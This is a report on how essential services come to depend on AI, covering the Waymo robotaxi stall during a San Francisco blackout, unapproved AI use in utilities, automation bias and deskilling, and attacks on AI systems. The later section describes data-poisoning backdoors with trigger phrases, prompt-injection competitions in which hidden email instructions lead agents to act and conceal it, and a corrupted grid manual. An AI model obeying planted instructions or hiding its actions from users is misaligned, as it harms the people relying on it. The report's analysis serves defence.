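On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile phone networks were also failing and that the driverless-taxi company Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. People posted videos of Waymo cars stopped at junctions, some with their hazard lights blinking, while other drivers swerved around them.

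Waymo designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But in uncertain cases, a car may send a remote employee a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

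Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in answer to questions from California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, although at about 3 p.m. the company started calling some of them back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests to the remote staff for confirmation rose far above normal, and the staff fell behind. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. It announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025), and cars were back on the roads by Sunday afternoon.

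A queue like this can grow quickly, because a staff large enough to help cars one at a time can be too small when hundreds have the same problem at once. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 15, so that a car waits a few seconds. If a blackout raises requests to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute and reaches 275 after 55 minutes. The last car in it will wait nearly 14 minutes, even though requests rose by only two thirds. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has not said how many people it had answering requests.

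The Commission counts any stop of at least two minutes in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area, nearly two for each of its 829 cars there. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it was apparently counting stops rather than cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA's figure of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve is consistent with the remainder. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour, which is plausible on a night when the city was telling residents to stay at home.

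The effect on emergency services was more serious than the small share of retrievals suggests. At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency crews, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. First responders had to move at least two cars themselves, and city staff complained that the company had taken almost an hour to respond in one case. Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. Its representatives would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car, the two figures most useful for judging the risk of a repeat.

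Some of the cars were also blocking one another. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing a jam like that may require moving particular cars first. That is hard if the software and the remote staff handle each car in isolation.

San Francisco did not depend heavily on Waymo for transport, because people who could not get a robotaxi could walk, take another car or stay at home. The harm came from robotaxis that stopped in the road. A measure of dependence that counts only work left undone would include the queue of scans left when scan-reading software fails, but it would miss this kind of harm. For AI that controls heavy objects, an estimate of the harm from an outage has to include the effects of those objects on people who were not using the service.

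The blackout also affected several safeguards at once. It put out the traffic lights, which created the need for help, and it disrupted phone networks and cut power at Waymo's own buildings on the day the company needed to get its cars off the streets. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI in infrastructure can handle uncertainty that statistics can represent but performs poorly in cascading failures that go beyond its training assumptions. Waymo's experience partly fits this argument. Its cars handled most dark junctions, so the weakest part of the system was the human backup, which the company had sized for ordinary days.

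Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. This should shorten the queue, but more cars will cross dark junctions without a person checking. Waymo is therefore accepting a slightly higher chance of a wrong decision to have fewer stationary cars. That may be a good trade, given how many dead signals the cars crossed successfully, but outsiders cannot easily check it without the data. Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission's new rules to address. Axios noted that in an earthquake or a large fire, hundreds of stopped robotaxis could keep emergency crews from reaching the people who need them.

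### Shadow AI

An infrastructure company may not know about much of the AI that its staff use. *Shadow AI* is the use of AI tools at work without the organisation's approval or oversight, as when an engineer at a water company pastes a fault report into a personal ChatGPT account.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organisations worked in energy, ten in water and sewerage and seven in communications. All but one reported shadow AI, meaning staff use of unapproved AI tools, and the exception had blocked such tools early. One interviewee guessed that 80% or 90% of people used them. Staff mostly wanted help with drafting, summarising documents, looking up regulations and writing code. Approved tools, usually Microsoft's Copilot, reduced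 shadow AI but did not end it.

This evidence does not show that Australian water supplies depend on ChatGPT. Most of the tasks could wait, and the interviewees reported no major incident, no shadow agents and no unapproved use in safety-critical systems. Their accounts are only partly reassuring, because the interviewees were senior staff describing activity that by definition happens outside their controls. Some said that administrators with high-level access, who can connect a model to far more than a clerk can, were also using unapproved tools.

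Shadow AI can also arrive inside software the company has already approved. Interviewees said suppliers switched on new AI features in routine updates, sometimes mentioning them only in small print, and changed the underlying model whenever they liked. A utility might assess a maintenance program in January, and by June an update might have added a language model that summarises fault reports. The assessment would no longer cover the software in use, even though nobody at the utility had broken a rule.

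Unofficial use of AI matters for dependence because continuity plans start from a list of what an organisation uses. If maintenance planners come to rely on an unofficial chatbot to rank hundreds of fault reports by urgency, the company's outage plan will not mention it because it isn't on the list. When the chatbot fails, managers will see only that maintenance has slowed down. If it instead ranks a dangerous fault too low, investigators may find no record of what the planners asked or what it answered.

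Regulators know less than operators about where essential services rely on AI. Australia's law on critical infrastructure requires operators to register assets, report cyber incidents and keep a risk-management programme. All three requirements depend on the operator knowing what it is running. An operator can file everything correctly and still leave the regulator unaware that a service has come to rely on an AI company abroad.

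Banning the tools may make their use harder to see. Staff who cannot reach a chatbot on a work computer can photograph the screen and use their phones, where, one interviewee said, "we can't see it at all". Several interviewees preferred monitoring, and one organisation's software for catching leaks of sensitive data had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

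## How reliance weakens human fallback

When an organisation installs its first AI system, it usually has a complete fallback, because the people who previously did the work are still there and remember how. Reliance can then weaken that fallback in three ways. People stop checking the system's output, lose the skill to do the work unaided, and their employer removes the staff, paper procedures and older systems that could have taken over.

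### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about the control of industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

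Taking over from an automatic system is hard, partly because skills fade without use. Someone who ran a plant by hand for years and then watched a computer do it may be a beginner again. Operators also need a sense of what the plant has been doing, and manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get it. Someone who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time. And when an operator has to step in, something unusual is probably wrong, so a person who is out of practice needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

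Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get almost no practice from real failures.

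This argument applies most directly to jobs that mainly involve monitoring an automated system. A radiologist who reads scans all day with an AI tool is still practising, but researchers need to measure whether that is enough to maintain the skill of reading them unaided.

### When people stop checking

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it causes two kinds of error: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. To detect it, researchers must compare people's decisions with and without the AI on cases where the AI is wrong. A high rate of agreement with the AI is weak evidence of the bias, because people should agree with a system that is usually right.

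Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews two such experiments in breast screening. In the first, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. In the second, ten British readers read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Both experiments included far more AI errors than a working clinic would see, so they show that AI errors can mislead trained readers but not how often this happens in practice.

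*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the doctors received the model's normal advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know each doctor's group scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the normal advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, and the gap after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points.

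The effect on doctors who read a wrong answer was probably larger than the average effect, because only half the cases contained errors and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group working without AI and no untrained group. It shows that the course did not make these doctors immune to wrong answers, but not whether the course helped.

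Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. Showing doctors how reliable a model is can restore some of the lost checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy record and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The ratings came from three other language models, so they would help against one compromised model but not in an outage that took down all four.

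### When people lose the skill

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines *deskilling* as the loss of a skill through long disuse. Measuring it would require showing that the same people's unaided performance had fallen, ideally in comparison with a similar group that never had the AI. People who learned the job with AI and never acquired the skill are not deskilled in this sense, but they are no more useful as a fallback than people who lost it.

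The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

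A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. In this case, Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors may have found fewer growths. The study has no record of how long they spent looking. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

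The later patients were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, since the rate fell most at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%.

The doctors' results *with* AI are the hardest for deskilling to explain. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Perhaps the AI made up for only part of a lost skill, but it seems at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were more rushed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

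A Norwegian trial found no such fall (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, which could be chance. The uncertainty for the experienced group still allows a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one.

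The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had given up the AI for good and had time to readjust, while the Polish doctors switched between working with and without it. A sudden outage is more like the Polish situation. The Norwegian design could miss any drop in a doctor's attention that began on the first day without AI and recovered within a month, but such a drop would still affect the patients examined on that first day.

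### Evidence from outside medicine

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) randomly assigned 354 people to solve fractions with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed the AI without warning before the last three of 15 problems. Those who had used it did worse on these three problems and gave up more readily. People are unlikely to forget fractions over twelve problems, so this looks more like a change in effort than a loss of skill, though either would weaken human fallback in an outage.

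Programmers show a similar gap between what they produce with AI and what they retain. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 participants who used AI averaged 0.89 on a coding test, while 26 who worked without it averaged 0.69. But only 48% of the AI group could then accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. Two days later the figures were 45% and 65%. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), developers said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when using AI, although they reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs.

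National bans more closely resemble an outage. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that when one country blocked ChatGPT, novice developers' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced developers showed no significant change. However, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which less experienced developers produced more and better work without AI, so the effect on novices is unsettled.

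AI can also teach, though how people use it seems to matter a great deal. Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that skill suffers when AI replaces practice but may grow faster when AI supplements it. In Yao's data on competitive programmers, signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement for most people, but not for those linked to elite contest teams. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that in an experiment with 95 undergraduates, guided use of AI substantially raised scores on a later unaided test, while unguided use made almost no difference.

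Employers can easily misjudge how well their staff would work without AI, because they mostly see assisted work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that people did worse on their own afterwards than their performance with AI had suggested. A manager who plans for an outage based on last month's assisted output would likewise overestimate what staff could do.

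### When organisations remove the alternative

Unlike the gradual loss of skill, removing a fallback takes a decision, such as cutting a post, no longer printing forms or cancelling the licence for an old program. These decisions are easy to record. An organisation can count the people who have done a task unaided in the past year, compare that number with the workload, and check whether the old system still starts. Few organisations publish such figures, so there is less evidence about removal than about checking or skill. Yet removal may do the most damage, because it can leave nobody to take over during an outage, whereas a doctor who is out of practice is still there.

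Removing the human fallback is tempting because that is often where the savings come from. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the number of readings by 44%, according to Sánchez. Suppose a clinic cuts its readers' hours by the same 44%, to 56% of what they were. In an outage, it could no longer have two people read every mammogram, which was the standard before AI, but it could have one person read each, which takes 50% of the original hours. The service would be worse but workable, and screening can usually wait a few days anyway. If the clinic cut hours below 50%, a queue would build up during an outage.

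Employers can also create a shortage of experienced staff by not hiring beginners. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites payroll data in which employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% from its peak in late 2022. The review warns of a shortage of senior developers in five to ten years, just when companies need people who can check AI-written code. Technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, so AI may not explain the whole fall. But Bainbridge raised the same concern, and a company that discovers the shortage during a crisis will not have time to train a senior engineer.

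### What this means when someone attacks the system

Weaker checking gives an attacker more time. Suppose an attacker makes a hospital's scan-reading tool miss two tumours a day, and the hospital investigates after ten complaints from staff. If radiologists catch 80% of the errors, the tenth complaint comes after about six days, and they will have missed two or three tumours. If they catch 20%, it comes after 25 days, and they will have missed 40. Cutting the catch rate to a quarter leads to sixteen times as many missed tumours, because each error is more likely to get through and the tampering also lasts longer.

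Real staff might take longer still, because tampering can look like ordinary bad performance. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers did so at one health system, the model missed two thirds of cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so they could not notice the pattern. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a competent attacker will try to hide the failure. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action because an attacker has altered a source it uses. The operator is short of time and accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure.

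When someone suspects that an AI system has been tampered with, whether to switch it off depends on how well people can work without it. Let *C* be the harm from a day without the AI, *L* the harm from a day of following a manipulated one, and *p* the probability that it has been manipulated. Switching off is better when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 20 and *C* is 2, a manager should switch the system off if *p* is above 10%. If lost skill and staff cuts raise *C* to 8, the threshold rises to 40%, and the system stays on while the manager waits for better evidence. Weaker checking also raises *L*, which should make managers quicker to act, but they can see the queue that a shutdown would cause and can only guess at the harm from an unconfirmed attack.

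### When lost skills matter

Some doctors reject the word "deskilling". Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, prefer "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else. They compare AI with calculators and autopilot, and consider the change unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading.

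A rough calculation suggests that colonoscopy patients as a group could be better off with deskilled doctors and a working AI than they were before. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that is right, and AI also lowers unassisted detection by the full 6 points seen in Poland, overall detection would fall below its old level only if the AI were missing from more than 8.1 / (8.1 + 6.0), or 57%, of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors working without AI in those trials may already have been deskilled. If that accounts for 6 of the 8.1 points, the true gain is 2.1 points and the threshold falls to 26%. No hospital would keep a tool that was unavailable that often.

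This calculation counts a missed adenoma the same on any day, which is reasonable for colonoscopy. It would be a poor guide for a grid control room, where one bad hour could outweigh years of slightly better balancing. The calculation also assumes everybody knows when the AI isn't working. A manipulated system can stay on without anyone noticing the problem, and doctors may do worse with it than they would alone.

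Society can safely lose a skill if the work can wait or something else can do it, and if people can recognise a wrong answer without that skill. Few people miss doing long division by hand, because calculators are everywhere and anyone can see that a restaurant bill is ten times too high. But a radiologist who can no longer find tumours unaided cannot tell from the scan that the software has missed one. Even so, a hospital needs only enough radiologists with that skill to read the urgent scans and notice when the software starts getting them wrong.

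## How AI systems are attacked and how an attack reaches the public

An attacker can interfere with an AI system by changing its training data, the inputs it receives, the software around it or the computers it runs on. Some attacks involve breaking into a company's network, but others need only a web page or a few pieces of tape.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the victim sees | Why the defence is incomplete |
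|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Something the system looks at, such as a road sign or a scan | A confident wrong answer | Developers cannot train a model on every possible alteration |
| Data poisoning | Some of the material a model learns from | Normal behaviour until a trigger appears | Testers do not know the trigger |
| Prompt injection | Text or images that a model reads while working | Often an ordinary-looking reply | Instructions and information reach the model in the same form |
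| Compromised supplier or update | A component, or the route by which updates arrive | A routine update | Deployers cannot inspect everything they install |
| Model theft | A copy of the model, or enough access to imitate it | Usually nothing | Customers need access to the model too |
| Denial of service | A flood of traffic, or a cable, power supply or building | An outage | A public service has to stay reachable |

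Comiter explained altered inputs with a story from before D-Day in 1944. The Allies set up inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German analysts who looked for the shapes and markings of tanks in aerial photographs took them for real ones. AI systems that recognise patterns have the same weakness, and the change that fools them can be too small for a person to notice. An attacker can alter an input without hacking the system, as the Belfer Center paper points out. As a defence, developers can add altered examples to the training data, but an attacker can then look for an alteration they left out.

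### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Data poisoning once seemed likely to become harder as models grew. *Safeguarding AI*, a primer by Fatima for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, suggested that models trained on large and varied data might be less prone to it. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

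Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of poisoned documents in the training text hardly affected whether an attack worked. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each with a snippet of ordinary writing followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

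With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it, but the attack failed when there were only 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in smaller experiments, including one in which the researchers trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared.

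Gibberish is easy to spot, and a hospital would soon switch off a model that produced it. Anthropic cautions in its account of the study that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. The Qwen model at the European university hospital has 18 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour.

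Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. An attacker may also find it harder to get a chosen page into a developer's training set than to write 250 of them. But 250 such documents in a training set of 260 billion tokens would be hard to find, because they would account for fewer than two of every million tokens. The study makes poisoning look more practical than before, but it does not show that anyone could use it to make a hospital's model give subtly dangerous advice.

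### Hidden instructions

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake part of a document for a request. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to exploit this weakness, which the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

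The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes came at a steady pace throughout, so the contestants were apparently not running out of ideas.

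The contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. But a real attacker might send a second email after the first one failed.

Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. The Decoder reports a different Gray Swan test, in which strong attacks got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that almost all attacks fail on some tasks but soon succeed on others. A hospital would need to know which of its tasks are vulnerable, and it could not learn that from an average.

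The next table gives results for later models, all published by the models' own developers. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, those for Opus 4.8 from a later VentureBeat report, those for Opus 5 from The Decoder, and the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding in a restricted setting | 0% in 200 attempts |
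| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Web browsing, without safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in outside material | 2.87% |

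These tests differ too much for a simple ranking, and even results for the same task can be misleading. Anthropic earlier reported an 8.0% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.5 in a browser without safeguards, far below the 31.5% for the newer Opus 4.8. The most likely explanation is that the later test used stronger attacks, since each new generation of models did better than the last in that test.

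Safeguards around the model provide much of the protection. They cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, and an improved set had cut the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%. A hospital that connects one of these models to its own software may not get those safeguards, so the developer's best figure may not apply to it.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it doesn't rule out a small remaining weakness. If 2.3% of the situations an attacker might exploit were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. Attackers also look for situations the test left out, rather than choosing at random.

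Progress has also been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training agents on a larger collection of attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection may mostly repeat one attack. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a commercial reason to look for failures, but a successful attack still shows that a model is vulnerable.

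### Can developers patch these weaknesses?

Comiter's 2019 claim that these weaknesses "currently cannot be fixed" has held up fairly well for prompt injection. Developers can block the attacks they know about, but a reworded attack may get through. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

Comiter allowed that researchers might eventually find a technical solution to some of these problems. One promising approach limits what hidden instructions can do, without relying on the model to recognise them. A design called CaMeL plans an agent's steps from the user's request alone, so a web page or email can supply information but cannot add steps. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes a version for groups of agents, which stopped every attack in one test. In another test, the share of tasks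 the agents completed was 3.2 percentage points lower than with separate safeguards on each agent.

Defenses can greatly reduce the risk from a flaw that cannot be fixed completely. An attack that works 0.5% of the time is much less dangerous than one that works 31.5% of the time. At the lower rate, an attacker with only one chance will usually fail, and one who needs hundreds of attempts is more likely to be noticed. The remaining risk still matters where a single success could cause severe harm.

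### Suppliers, stolen models and outages

In July 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, an assistant for programmers, and inserted malicious instructions into the official product. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, reports that the product had 964,000 installations and that only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. Anyone who received the altered version would have seen a normal update from a trusted supplier. Keeping the product's code secure would have stopped this attack, whether or not the AI model could resist hidden instructions.

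Model theft mainly hurts the developer at first. A thief can copy the model's files or use distillation, which means questioning the model repeatedly and training an imitation on its answers. ARI quotes a White House memorandum from April 2026 that describes "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil leading US models. Theft endangers the public because the thief can practise attacks on a private copy as often as they like without the developer seeing.

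Anybody can download the files of an open-weight model, such as the European hospital's Qwen, so attackers can practise on it without having to steal it. But an attack that works on one model may not work on another. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models in the competition, although they also found some strategies that worked across several model families.

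Denial of service requires no knowledge of how AI works. An attacker can flood a service with requests, cut its cables or destroy its data centre. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to ARI. Improving a model would not protect it from physical attack, so a deployer's main defence is its fallback.

### From a corrupted manual to a blackout

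Thapa and colleagues constructed an electricity grid scenario that shows how a small change to a document could eventually harm the public. A company that runs high-voltage lines buys an AI assistant to help with incidents, maintenance and operating decisions. The assistant looks things up in engineering manuals, incident tickets, suppliers' notices and notes on the grid's layout, and an attacker corrupts one of these sources.

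Thapa and colleagues list the safeguards this scenario calls for. Each can be matched to a step:

| Step | What goes wrong | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The attacker alters a manual, notice or update | Checking where each source came from and whether anyone has changed it |
| Advice | The assistant recommends something plausible but unsafe | Strict limits on what the assistant may recommend or do |
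| Decision | A hurried operator accepts the advice | A rule that sends risky actions to a second person |
| Spread | Nearby equipment comes under strain, and other tools reuse the false information | A map of which tools and systems depend on one another |
| Recovery | Staff cannot tell what failed, or whether the utility or the supplier should act | Procedures that work without the assistant, and a rehearsed plan for AI incidents |

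Suppose a power line can safely carry 1,200 amps, and the attacker changes the figure in the manual to 800. An alarm sounds, and the assistant advises the operator to set the line's protective equipment to disconnect it at 800 amps. The operator has several other alarms to deal with and follows the advice because it looks cautious. When demand rises in the evening, the current passes 800 amps and the equipment disconnects a healthy line. Its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and disconnect as well, cutting off households that have never heard of the assistant.

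The altered page contains a false number but no hidden instruction. A defence that stops an agent from following instructions in outside text would probably let the page through, because the agent is supposed to take facts from the manual. Checking the source is therefore the most valuable safeguard, but it would fail if the attacker had changed the page at the supplier before the supplier approved it and sent it out.

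If four safeguards each caught half of all attacks independently, only one attack in 16 would get past them all. In practice, they may fail together because they rely on the same source. An operator who checks the assistant's advice against the manual might find the same wrong number there, and so might a colleague who gives a second opinion. At least one check has to use a source that the assistant does not, such as a reading from the line itself or an older printed copy of the settings.

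The problem can last longer if other software, such as a maintenance planner or a demand forecaster, has copied the false limit. Correcting the manual will not correct those copies, so the same mistake may happen again after the utility restores the line.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The grid attack is invented, and most evidence about attacks on AI comes from demonstrations. Souly and colleagues poisoned models they had trained for the purpose, and the emails in Gray Swan's competition were staged. Some demonstrations use real products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The teams were looking for weaknesses, not trying to harm the public.

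There is also evidence of danger to ordinary business systems. The altered Amazon product reached the official marketplace and failed only by luck. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract an organisation's data without any user clicking on anything. This shows that a widely sold product was vulnerable, but not that criminals exploited it. However, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents.

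There is much less public evidence of confirmed attacks on AI in essential services. ARI wants the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, so it has good reason to cite the most alarming cases. The documented cases it gives of adversaries targeting or using AI infrastructure are the Iranian strikes on computing centres and a Chinese university's use of advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. Neither case involved manipulating an AI system that a hospital or utility relied on. Thapa and colleagues, who write about AI security in critical infrastructure, use an imaginary grid as their main example.

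This suggests that well-documented cases are rare, but it doesn't prove that there have been none. Tampering can look like ordinary bad performance, and a utility that discovers an attack may prefer not to publicise it.

A sceptic can reasonably reply that conventional intrusion still causes most of the damage. Fatima notes that researchers have often studied attacks on AI in controlled settings, and considers ordinary security work, such as finding and fixing known flaws, still the most important. The examples in this field are consistent with that view. The phishing email that shut down a county health service's computers disrupted care for months, whereas the altered Amazon product did nothing. But a few examples can't establish which kind of attack does more damage, and the Amazon case is hard to classify because the attacker got in by exploiting a flaw in the product and then left instructions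 for an AI. Putting ordinary security first is probably right for a hospital with a small security budget, since strong passwords and timely updates would protect its AI as well as everything else.

The sceptic's argument relies on a record from a time when there was less to attack. For example, a lack of attacks on AI agents in hospitals before 2025 is weak evidence of safety, because hardly any hospitals were using them then.

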